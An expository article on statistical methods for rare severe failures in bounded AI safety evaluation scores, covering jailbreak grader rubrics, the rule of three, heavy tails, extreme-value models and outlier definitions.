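# Outliers, heavy tails and extreme-value models for rare failures in bounded evaluation scores

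## Bounded scores and rare failures

Developers usually test an AI system before release by grading its answers to a set of prompts. The grades are often bounded, meaning they have a minimum and a maximum, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1 or a mark out of 10. Most answers are graded as harmless. The answers that worry developers may turn up once in ten thousand prompts, or once in a million, so a test of ordinary size may contain none.

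Statistics has many tools for rare and extreme values. Some flag outliers, values far from the rest of a sample. Others describe heavy tails, where very large values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Extreme-value theory extrapolates from the highest values in a sample to higher ones not yet observed. Much of this work concerns quantities whose exact upper limit is unknown, such as flood heights and insurance losses. A score that stops at 1 has a known limit, so it takes some care to work out which of these tools still apply and which failures they can find.

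### Three types of score

By convention, a score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is worse. Shifting and rescaling converts any other fixed range to this one.

A continuous rating can fall anywhere in the range. Some graders approximate one by adding up many small marks. JADES, a grader for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions, marks the answer to each on five levels and combines the marks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six jailbreak graders. Four return only yes or no, while JADES and one other return a score between 0 and 1, which researchers then compare with a threshold to get a verdict.

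The other is StrongREJECT, and it is a good example of a graded rubric with few levels. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model judge whether an answer is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Only nine values are possible: 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. Every refusal lands on exactly 0, and nothing can land between 0.875 and 1. Bloom, an evaluation tool from the AI developer Anthropic, works with a similar rubric. A judge model marks each test conversation from 1 to 10, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, report the share of conversations that score 7 or more, typically out of 100. The average mark is available as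 a separate figure.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability p of a prompt as the probability that a single sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Each answer either shows the behaviour or does not, but p can take any value between 0 and 1. Evaluators can estimate p by sampling many answers and taking the share that are bad, though 100 samples will rarely distinguish a p of 0.001 from a p of 0. If the unwanted behaviour is producing one specific piece of text, they can instead compute p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Small positive values are common. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*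 (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5 per cent in tests that repeated fixed prompts many times, even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

### Terms for rare scores

A case is anything that receives one score, such as a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. Let X be the score of a randomly chosen case. A severe failure is a case whose score exceeds a high threshold t, which the evaluator sets in advance. The failure rate ε is the share of all cases that are severe failures. This rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a stricter grader that also flags borderline answers raises the rate even when the model stays the same.

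Developers score an evaluation set of m cases before release, and the system then meets a far larger number, n, in deployment. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed models. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in the real world. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one prompt, n would exceed a billion, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce more than 100,000 failures.

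The survival function S(x) is the probability that a case scores above x:

S(x) = P(X > x).

S falls from left to right and reaches 0 at or before the top of the scale. Its value at the threshold t is the failure rate, ε = S(t). Conversely, the one-in-n score Q(n) is the score that one case in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. If the distribution has gaps or piles and no score fits exactly, Q(n) is the lowest score that at most one case in n exceeds.

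Sorting the m scores of an evaluation from lowest to highest gives its order statistics, X₍₁₎ ≤ X₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₘ₎. The highest is a rough estimate of Q(m), and the tenth highest is a steadier estimate of Q(m/10). If m is 1,000, no order statistic directly estimates Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues forecast such quantities by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set.

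The mean μ is the average score. The standard deviation σ measures how widely scores spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For scores between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, which it reaches only when half the cases score 0 and the other half score 1.

For elicitation probabilities there is a complication. An evaluator can call a prompt a severe failure when its p exceeds t, but prompts with low p also do damage in bulk. If deployment brings n prompts and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one bad answer is

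1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 prompts each have a probability p of 0.001 of producing a failure, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is more than 99.99 per cent. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when every individual p is low.

### What the ceiling limits

A maximum score of 1 doesn't limit how much harm an answer can do. StrongREJECT gives a 1 to any answer that is specific and convincing enough, so an answer that helps with petty fraud can score the same as one that helps with mass violence.

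Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes the general version of this argument by contrasting yes/no forecasts with open-ended losses. A common shortcut estimates the expected loss from events beyond a size K as K times the probability of exceeding K. For bell-curve losses, the shortcut becomes accurate as K grows. But if the probability of a loss above K falls in proportion to K^(−α), with α greater than 1, the true figure is α/(α − 1) times the shortcut. That is about 7.7 times for α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration. Taleb adds that a loss with a remote ceiling, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, behaves in practice as if it had none. The count of scores above a threshold is therefore a poor guide to total damage, though it may still be a good guide to whether failures occur.

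Compression near the ceiling can also hide differences between models. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models on the worst 5 per cent of prompts, using the probability that an answer is harmful in at least one respect. Most models average above 0.96 on this measure, so their scores differ little. On an unbounded measure of accumulated risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 1.69 in the same tail and Mistral-Large scores 5.99.

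What the ceiling does limit, and very tightly, is the effect of rare failures on the mean. Let μ₀ be the average score of the cases that are not severe failures and μ₁ the average score of those that are. Then

μ = (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁ = μ₀ + ε(μ₁ − μ₀).

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in brackets is at most 1, and the failures raise the mean by at most ε. In insurance, by contrast, one enormous claim in 10,000 can dominate the average loss and so be noticeable from the average alone.

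A low mean is weak evidence of safety. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that, for any mean μ and any threshold τ above it, a share α of cases can exceed τ while the mean stays at or below μ, provided that ατ < μ. The proof places a share α of scores just above τ and the rest at 0. With a mean of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, any share of severe failures below 11.1 per cent is therefore possible. Markov's inequality rules out larger shares, because the share of non-negative scores above τ cannot exceed μ/τ. Training has the same weakness because models learn by minimising an average loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this leaves them prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

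### Counting failures

The obvious alternative to averaging is to count. If cases are independent and each is a severe failure with probability ε, then the probability that an evaluation of m cases contains no failure is

(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm).

If an evaluation of m cases finds no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the ε for which a clean result has a probability of 5 per cent. Solving (1 − ε)^m = 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/m, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug safety staff use this result, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. By the same equation, an evaluator needs about 3/ε cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

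Kaur calculated the probability of a clean result on AI safety tests for several failure rates and test sizes, as shown in the table. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| Failure rate ε | m = 520 | m = 2,100 | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 | Cases needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
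| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Existing test suites are large enough for a clean result to be real evidence against failures as common as one in 100, but they are too small by a factor of ten or more for failures at one in 10,000. A clean run on 520 prompts puts an upper bound of about one in 174 on the failure rate, and Kaur recommends that laboratories publish that bound instead of just stating that no harmful output appeared. Even for models with no failures at an evaluation size of one million, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concerns errors on school mathematics problems, reports an upper limit of 5.3 in a million. (The numerator is 5.3 rather than 3 because the equation uses 0.005 instead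 of 0.05.) Methods that steer sampling towards likely failures can need fewer cases, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows for harmful answers to a given prompt.

The formulas assume independent cases, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases. Kaur's correction divides m by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a first approximation, but clustering certainly makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate.

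The failure rate also depends on what counts as a case. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer that graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Evaluators sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad answers. As Kaur observes, these figures put limits on the failure rate per prompt (0.33 to 3.09 per cent) but not on the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

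A test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send.

### A running example

In a made-up example, 9,999 of every 10,000 prompts are ordinary and score 0.3 × B, where B follows a Beta(2,4) distribution. This distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, with density 20b(1 − b)³ and a mean of one third. Ordinary scores therefore average 0.1, cluster around 0.075 and never exceed 0.3. The one remaining prompt scores 0.95. The threshold for a severe failure is 0.9, so the failure rate ε is 0.0001.

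Suppose a developer tests a system on m = 1,000 prompts, and the system fails severely on 1 prompt in 10,000. The probability of seeing no failure is 0.9999^1,000, or 90.5 per cent. If the developer sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, which is correct but thirty times the true rate. The result is also only weak evidence that the system never fails. A developer who initially thought this failure rate and a rate of zero equally likely would still give this one a probability of 47.5 per cent. In deployment, the system then receives n = 1,000,000 prompts and fails severely on about 100 of them, give or take 20.

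The mean does not help detect the failures, because they raise it by only 0.000085, from 0.1 to 0.100085. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.054, so the average of 1,000 scores varies by chance by about 0.0017 from one evaluation to the next, twenty times the shift. Even an average over a million scores has a chance error of about 0.00005, so the shift would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

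By contrast, the one-in-n score Q(n) is about 0.264 at n = 1,000, 0.3 at n = 10,000, and 0.95 for any larger n. The distribution has no scores between 0.3 and 0.95, so the ordinary scores do not rise gradually towards the failures, however many the developer collects.

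## Heavy tails, and why a bounded score cannot have one

A score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a heavy tail, because the heaviness of a tail depends on how S(x) behaves as x grows without limit. Standard examples of heavy-tailed quantities are financial losses and war deaths. The idea seems to suit rare failures because they are also extreme and easy to miss in a small sample.

### Definitions of a heavy tail

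Three definitions of a heavy tail are in common use. The broadest requires S(x) to fall more slowly than every decaying exponential, which means that e^(tx)S(x) grows without bound as x increases, for every t > 0.

A narrower definition requires a power law. Klebanov (2016), in *Big Outliers Versus Heavy Tails*, states it as the existence of positive numbers α and λ such that

x^α S(x) → λ as x → ∞.

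For large x, the probability S(x) of exceeding x is then roughly λ/x^α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling x halves S(x) if α is 1 and divides it by eight if α is 3.

Other definitions of heavy tails use moments. The p-th moment of X is the average of X^p. Some definitions require infinite variance, which for a positive quantity means an infinite second moment, while others require only that some moment be infinite.

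Three textbook distributions show where the definitions differ. The exponential distribution with mean 1 has S(x) = e^(−x). The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Pareto distribution is a pure power law, with S(x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, and its p-th moment is finite only if p is less than α.

| Distribution | S(10) | S(100) | Slower than every exponential? | Power law? | Infinite variance? | Some infinite moment? |
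|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 4 × 10^(−44) | No | No | No | No |
| Lognormal | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any score from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No | No | No |

The lognormal distribution and the Pareto distribution with α = 2 give almost the same probability of exceeding 10, but the Pareto probability of exceeding 100 is nearly fifty times as high. This difference would be hard to detect in a sample with few values above 10.

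A score between 0 and 1 fails every test for a heavy tail. No case scores above 1, so S(x) is 0 from x = 1 onwards, and so are e^(tx)S(x) and x^α S(x). The average of X^p can't exceed 1 for any positive p. Changing the maximum score to 10 or a million only changes the point at which S reaches 0.

The same reasoning rules out most of the usual examples of heavy tails. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (Klebanov and Volchenkova, 2015) points out that financial values have a limit because the world contains a finite amount of money. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) adds the sizes of computer files, which one common file system caps at 4 gigabytes, and insurance losses, which reinsurance contracts cap. Strictly speaking, only models of these quantities have heavy tails, not the quantities themselves. Such a model can still be good if the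 ceiling is far above the largest observed value.

### Squeezing a heavy tail into a fixed range

Any heavy-tailed quantity can become a bounded one through a change of scale. Klebanov drew 200 values from a Pareto distribution and found that the gap between the two largest was 40 to 50 times the typical gap between neighbours. He then replaced each value with its arctangent, a function that keeps rising but never reaches π/2, or about 1.57. The top gap shrank to 10 to 15 times the typical one, and the heavy tail was gone because the new values had a maximum. Yet taking the tangent of each new value recovers the original exactly, so the change loses no information. (Nor does a maximum prevent outliers: *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) proves that bounded distributions can have more of them than unbounded ones.)

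Klebanov concludes that statisticians should study extreme values together with the process that generates them. If the process adds quantities, for example, the original scale has a meaning that the arctangents lack. Harm often adds up this way, so the total harm from a million answers is the sum of the harm from each, but the sum of their compressed scores doesn't measure total harm.

A simple scoring rule shows what happens to the tail index. Suppose that the harm H of an answer follows a Pareto distribution with index α, and that a grader reports the score X = 1 − 1/H. A harm of 10 scores 0.9, a harm of 100 scores 0.99 and a harm of a million scores 0.999999. The score exceeds 1 − δ exactly when the harm exceeds 1/δ, so

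P(X > 1 − δ) = P(H > 1/δ) = δ^α.

The index of the harm is now the rate at which scores thin out near 1.

| α | Average harm | Average score | Share above 0.9 | Share above 0.99 | One-in-a-million score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite | 0.67 | 31.6% | 10% | 0.999999999999 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.999999 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.99 |

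When α = 1, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the average harm is infinite. Converting the average score back to harm does not give the average harm. When α = 2, for example, the average score of one third converts to a harm of 1.5, but the true average is 2.

But an evaluator has to know the scoring rule to infer α from the scores. Suppose instead that harm has an exponential distribution, with S(h) = e^(−αh), and that the grader reports 1 − e^(−H). The probability of a score above 1 − δ is again δ^α, so heavy-tailed and light-tailed harm can produce identical score distributions under different scoring rules. Real rubrics, such as StrongREJECT's, rarely include a formula that links the score to a quantity of harm.

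Rounding loses further information. If a grader rounded 1 − 1/H to the nearest eighth, the spacing of StrongREJECT's scale, every harm above 16 would score exactly 1. Harms of 20 and 20 million would then get the same score, and no later transformation could separate them.

### Why a sample cannot settle the tail index

Even with a known scoring rule and unrounded scores, estimating α requires an assumption about cases that nobody has seen. Klebanov argues this from the definition of α as a limit that depends only on S(x) at arbitrarily large x. Two distributions that agree beyond some point therefore have the same α, even if they differ below it. A finite sample contains no information about S beyond the sample's largest value, so it cannot determine α without restrictions on the possible distributions.

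For any distribution of harm, we can build two versions that are identical except in the top millionth of cases, where one has a power-law tail with an index of 0.5 and the other has a power-law tail with an index of 5. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing nothing from the top millionth, and such a sample is equally likely under both versions. Given such a sample, any estimator will give the same answer for both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem, because the two versions can be made to differ only further out in the tail.

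For scores, the unseen region lies between the highest observed score and 1. Suppose a system never scores above 0.3 except on one prompt in 10,000, where it fails severely. If no severe failure appears in testing, its scores look just like those of a system that never scores above 0.3 at all.

Klebanov, Kakosyan and Karlova (2016), in *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula that defines the tail index α in theory, but they say its true value cannot be found from data this way. For power-law data, under some technical conditions, the probability that the largest value is at least r times the second largest approaches r^(−α) as the sample grows. With α = 1, the largest value is at least double the second largest in about half of all very large samples, and with α = 2 in about a quarter. But repeated samples of 1,000 can only be used to estimate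 the probability for samples of 1,000, which may be far from its limit.

Analysts estimate tail indices, often with Hill's estimator, which takes the k largest values, divides each by the k-th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For power-law data the result should be close to 1/α. To test the estimator on other data, Klebanov and Volchenkova simulated samples of 10,000 from a distribution with an exponential tail. The average estimate was 0.37 with k = 100, 0.65 with k around 460 and 1.39 with k around 1,600, which correspond to tail indices of about 2.7, 1.5 and 0.7. An index of 0.7 implies an infinite mean, but the distribution they used has a finite mean and a variance of 2.

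Hill's estimator errs in the opposite direction when applied directly to scores. If the k-th highest score is 0.9, the ratio of any higher score to it cannot exceed 1/0.9, so the estimate is at most 0.105 and the implied index is at least 9.5. These limits hold even if the underlying harm has an infinite mean.

A textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart is more optimistic. In the book's description, the publisher blames the controversy over heavy tails on flawed statistics and promises methods for estimating them with confidence. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. As Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky explain, Hill's estimator converges to 1/α if the data have a power-law tail and k grows at a suitable rate. Klebanov objects to assuming a power-law tail, which the data can make more or less plausible over the observed range but can't establish beyond it.

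His own remedy is to restrict how slowly S can fall. One version applies to quantities above 1 and assumes that −log S(x)/log x never decreases as x grows. It then follows that, for u > v > 1,

S(u) ≤ S(v)^(log u / log v).

If 1 per cent of harms exceed 10, at most 0.01 per cent can exceed 100. When a harm H is scored as 1 − 1/H, this means that if 1 per cent of cases score above 0.9, at most 0.01 per cent can score above 0.99. With a Pareto distribution, the share is exactly 0.01 per cent.

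This is useful if the assumption holds, but rare failures can violate it badly. In the made-up system, one prompt in 10,000 scores above 0.3. If we convert its scores to harms with the same rule and apply the inequality, the share of prompts scoring above 0.9 should be less than 10^(−25). The actual share is one in 10,000, because every prompt that scores above 0.3 scores 0.95.

### Bounded data that look heavy-tailed

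Data can look heavy-tailed even when they have a definite upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 events, mostly wars, from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. A power law fitted to the death tolls has an index below 1, which implies an infinite average toll. The true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive, or 7.2 billion in 2015. But the worst conflict in the data killed 19 per cent of the world's population, so the observations stop well short of the limit.

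Their solution is to remove the ceiling, fit a power law and then put the ceiling back. They first scale each death toll to the 2015 world population. If Y is the scaled toll, L a lower limit and C the ceiling, they define

Z = L + C log((C − L)/(C − Y)).

Z equals L when Y equals L and goes to infinity as Y approaches C. The transformation changes values far below the ceiling very little. With C at 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million, and 19 per cent of the population (1.37 billion) becomes 1.52 billion. The effect is large near the ceiling, where 90 per cent of the population (6.48 billion) becomes 16.6 billion. Cirillo and Taleb call the distribution of Z the dual distribution.

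They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the values of Z above 145,000. The fitted shape parameter is 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. For a power law this parameter is 1/α, so α is about 0.63 and the mean of Z is infinite. Converting the fitted distribution back to deaths gives a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data:

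shadow mean = L + (C − L) e^a a^α Γ(1 − α, a), with a = αs/C.

Here s is the fitted scale and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. The sample average is lower because the largest possible wars account for much of the expected toll but are too rare to appear in the record.

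Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases their estimate only to 40.4 million. The tail index matters much more. Putting their published parameters into the formula gives about 30.5 million rather than 36.9 million, and moving the shape parameter down or up by one standard error gives about 22 million or 42 million. Cirillo and Taleb also resampled the data 100,000 times and found a shape parameter of 1 or less in under 0.5 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the observed tolls look heavy-tailed, but it can't show that the same power law continues from the worst recorded war to the end of humanity, as the shadow mean requires. They note that modern weapons and global connections make possible a worldwide war that was not possible in antiquity, and such a war might well follow a different pattern.

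Cirillo and Taleb largely agree with Klebanov on what the data can reveal about the ceiling. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they apply the method to 72 epidemics and say that bounded and unbounded tails are indistinguishable in virtually all finite samples. The ceiling therefore has to come from prior knowledge, such as the size of the world population. Klebanov would ask for a similar justification for the power law.

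How the distribution ends at the ceiling is also an assumption. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes two alternatives to its smooth transformation. One cuts the power law off at the ceiling and spreads the missing probability over the lower values. The other puts that probability at the ceiling, much as a grader gives the top mark to everything beyond a certain point. Taleb and Cirillo report that the sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than the smooth transformation, especially when α is below 1.

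Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky judge whether a ceiling on power-law data matters by how many values in the sample would be expected to exceed it if it were removed. They call the truncation soft if this number shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and hard if it grows without limit. For tail indices below 2, sums of softly truncated values behave as though there were no ceiling, while sums of hard-truncated values approach a normal distribution. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fit to the unscaled death tolls, only about 0.14 of the 331 conflicts would be expected to exceed 7.2 billion deaths, so it's unsurprising that the ceiling had no visible effect.

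Test scores are usually much closer to their ceiling, which makes the dual distribution less useful for them. With L = 0 and C = 1, the transformation becomes −log(1 − X). It turns a score of 0.9 into 2.3, so the transformed values no longer resemble the originals over the range that evaluators observe. If the score is 1 − 1/H and the harm H is Pareto, the transformed score is log H, which has an exponential tail for every α. Someone who applied the method to these scores would find a light tail even if the average harm were infinite.

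## Outliers, and why bounded distributions can produce many

A bounded score cannot have a heavy tail, but it can have outliers, single observations that stand apart from the rest of a sample. In the made-up system, where no ordinary prompt scores above 0.3, a severe failure at 0.95 is an obvious outlier. A general definition is harder to give, and statisticians have tried several. Under one, the distributions with the most outliers are bounded, while under another, no bounded distribution keeps producing outliers as the sample grows.

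### Definitions of an outlier

In 1777, Daniel Bernoulli objected to astronomers discarding measurements that looked too far off, saying he saw no clear line between those to reject and those to keep. Balcıoğlu and Gürerk (2022), in *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics*, quote his complaint and say that statisticians still have no agreed definition of an outlier. They also quote Grubbs, who wrote in 1969 that an outlier may be an extreme but genuine result of chance or come from a mistake in the procedure or the recording.

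Hawkins (1980) describes an outlier as an observation so different from the rest that it raises the suspicion that a "different mechanism" produced it. Safety evaluators look for something close to this, since a successful jailbreak, loosely speaking, sets off a different mechanism from a prompt that the model refuses. The mechanism isn't visible in a list of scores, but Hawkins names two signs that are: a large gap between the outliers and the other values, and a large deviation on a standardised scale.

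In *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*, Klebanov and Volchenkova instead define an outlier relative to a model, as an observation that is impossible or extremely unlikely under that model. They call an observation with a small but positive probability β a β-outlier. Under a normal (bell-curve) model with the mean and standard deviation of the made-up system, a score of 0.95 or more has a probability of about 10^(−55), but a score of 0.95 is unremarkable in a sample of 10,000 under a model in which one prompt in 10,000 scores 0.95. An observation can therefore stop being an outlier when the analyst changes the model, and Klebanov and Volchenkova accept this. They argue that if unusual values keep appearing whenever someone repeats an experiment, the values belong to the experiment and calling them errors is misleading.

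In a continuous model every exact value has probability zero, so β has to be the probability of a region, such as all scores at least as high as the one observed. The cut-off for β also has to fall as the sample grows, because a sample of a million cases will probably contain something with a one-in-a-million probability. The normal model is a poor benchmark for bounded scores. With the mean and standard deviation of the made-up system, it puts about 3 per cent of scores below zero, so an evaluator could reject the model without seeing any failures.

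The distance definition needs no model. A value is an outlier at level κ if it lies more than κ standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of this is

p(κ; X) = P(|X − μ| > κσ).

*Outliers* (Dudley, 2005) cites a textbook that sets κ at 5. A normal variable falls more than 5 standard deviations from its mean fewer than 6 times in 10 million. In the made-up system, no ordinary score lies more than 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, while the severe failures lie 15.7 above it. The outliers at κ = 5 are therefore exactly the severe failures, but lowering κ to 3 adds about 11 ordinary prompts for every severe failure.

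In practice an evaluator has to estimate μ and σ from the sample, and an outlier shifts both estimates. Dudley points out that a value can lie five sample standard deviations from the sample mean only if the sample has at least 27 observations. In a group of ten people that includes Bill Gates, his wealth is plainly an outlier, but the rule cannot detect it. An evaluator who split a test into topics of 20 prompts each could not use the rule to find outliers within a topic either.

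Quartiles are much less sensitive to extreme values. *Tails and probabilities for p-outside values* (2019) traces their use in identifying outliers to the box plots that Tukey introduced in 1977. One version of the rule counts a value as an outlier if it is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than three times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the two quartiles. Dudley objects that if at least three-quarters of days are dry, both quartiles of daily rainfall are zero, and any rain at all is an outlier. Refusals cause the same problem with StrongREJECT scores. If a model refuses more than 75 per cent of prompts, any answer that scores above 0 is an outlier, even one that scores 0.125.

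Under the gap definition of Klebanov and colleagues, which does not use the mean, the largest value in a sample is an outlier if it is at least r times the second largest, for a chosen r above 1. Balcıoğlu and Gürerk object that this rule can identify only one outlier and that small changes to a few data points can reverse the result. Their alternative compares sums of the lower values with sums of the higher ones, so several values can count as outliers at once.

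A large gap is also weak evidence of a heavy tail. Klebanov drew 200 values from an exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy, and the gap between the two largest values was 30 to 35 times the typical gap.

### How a heavy tail can lose its outliers

Klebanov and Volchenkova use the distance definition to dispute a common inference in finance. Changes in stock indices such as the Dow Jones are more than five standard deviations from their average far too often for a normal distribution, and some are more than ten away. Analysts correctly conclude that the changes are not normally distributed, and then conclude that their distribution has a heavy tail. Klebanov and Volchenkova say the second conclusion has no mathematical justification.

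Their first theorem concerns stable laws. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent values from it has the same distribution as a single value, apart from location and scale. The normal distribution is stable, with an index α of 2. Every other stable law has an index below 2 and infinite variance. A variable belongs to the domain of attraction of a stable law if sums of many independent copies of it, suitably shifted and rescaled, approach that law. Pareto variables with a tail index below 2 are the standard example.

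Let x̄ₙ be the average of a sample of n values and sₙ its standard deviation. Theorem 2.1 states that for a variable in the domain of attraction of a strictly stable law with α below 2, and for any positive k,

P(|X − x̄ₙ| > k sₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The proof uses the fact that the sample standard deviation sₙ grows without limit when the variance is infinite. For a power law, sₙ grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1/2), so with α = 1, a sample 100 times as large has a standard deviation about ten times as large. The distribution of a single value X doesn't depend on the sample size, so the probability that X lies more than k sₙ from the average shrinks to zero.

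Klebanov and Volchenkova go too far in concluding that many heavy-tailed distributions produce no outliers at all in large enough samples. Their theorem shows that the share of outliers tends to zero, but the number can still rise. For a power law with index α below 2, the share falls like n^(α/2 − 1), so the expected number grows like n^(α/2). For a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the expected number beyond five sample standard deviations is about 0.13√n, or about 13 in a sample of 10,000 and 127 in a million, compared with 0.006 and 0.6 for a normal distribution.

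The Pareto share falls below the normal share only when the sample reaches about 50 billion observations. Klebanov and Volchenkova attribute the outliers that analysts see in heavy-tailed data to samples that are too small, but by this calculation almost every sample anyone collects is too small.

The theorem also depends on measuring distance in standard deviations. Sample quartiles converge as the sample grows, even if the variance is infinite. For the same Pareto distribution, the lower and upper quartiles are 4/3 and 4, so the quartile rule counts every value above 12 as an outlier. That is one value in 12 at any sample size, compared with about 2 in a million for a normal distribution.

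Scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite variance, so Theorem 2.1 does not apply to them. The sample mean and standard deviation approach μ and σ, and the share of outliers approaches p(κ; X). Klebanov, Temnov and Kakosyan (2016) point out in *Some Contra-Arguments for the Use of Stable Distributions in Financial Modeling* that this limit is positive for every unbounded distribution with finite variance. For a bounded distribution, it is positive only if some scores lie more than κσ from the mean. If some do, the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of cases.

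### The largest possible share of outliers

Theorem 2.2 compares bounded and unbounded distributions directly. For any variable X that is symmetric about zero and has finite variance, and for any κ above 1, it states that some bounded variable X* satisfies

p(κ; X) ≤ p(κ; X*).

The theorem is true, and a short proof shows that symmetry is unnecessary. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of outliers in any distribution with a finite, positive variance:

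p(κ; X) < 1/κ².

Outliers must make up less than 1/κ² of the scores. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, and each outlier's squared distance is more than κ²σ², so a share of 1/κ² or more would by itself push the average above σ².

A variable that equals −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities p/2, 1 − p and p/2 has mean 0 and variance p, so the values −1 and 1 lie 1/√p standard deviations from the mean. If p is below 1/κ², this distance exceeds κ and the share of outliers is exactly p. Since p(κ; X) is below 1/κ², we can choose a positive p that is at least p(κ; X) and below 1/κ². The three-point variable then has at least as large a share of outliers as X. At κ = 5, its share can be any value below 4 per cent, which is about 70,000 times the share for a normal distribution.

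The published proof uses a different argument and contains an error. For any A above κσ, it replaces every value at least A from zero with zero. This lowers the standard deviation, so some values that were just below the outlier threshold now count as outliers. But the replacement also removes every outlier beyond A, and the printed calculation gives the removed probability the wrong sign.

Cutting off a tail is a poor way to create outliers. For a normal variable and κ = 5, a cut just above 5σ reduces the share of outliers from about 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 10 billion. The cut increases the share only if A is above about 367σ, which a normal variable will never reach in practice.

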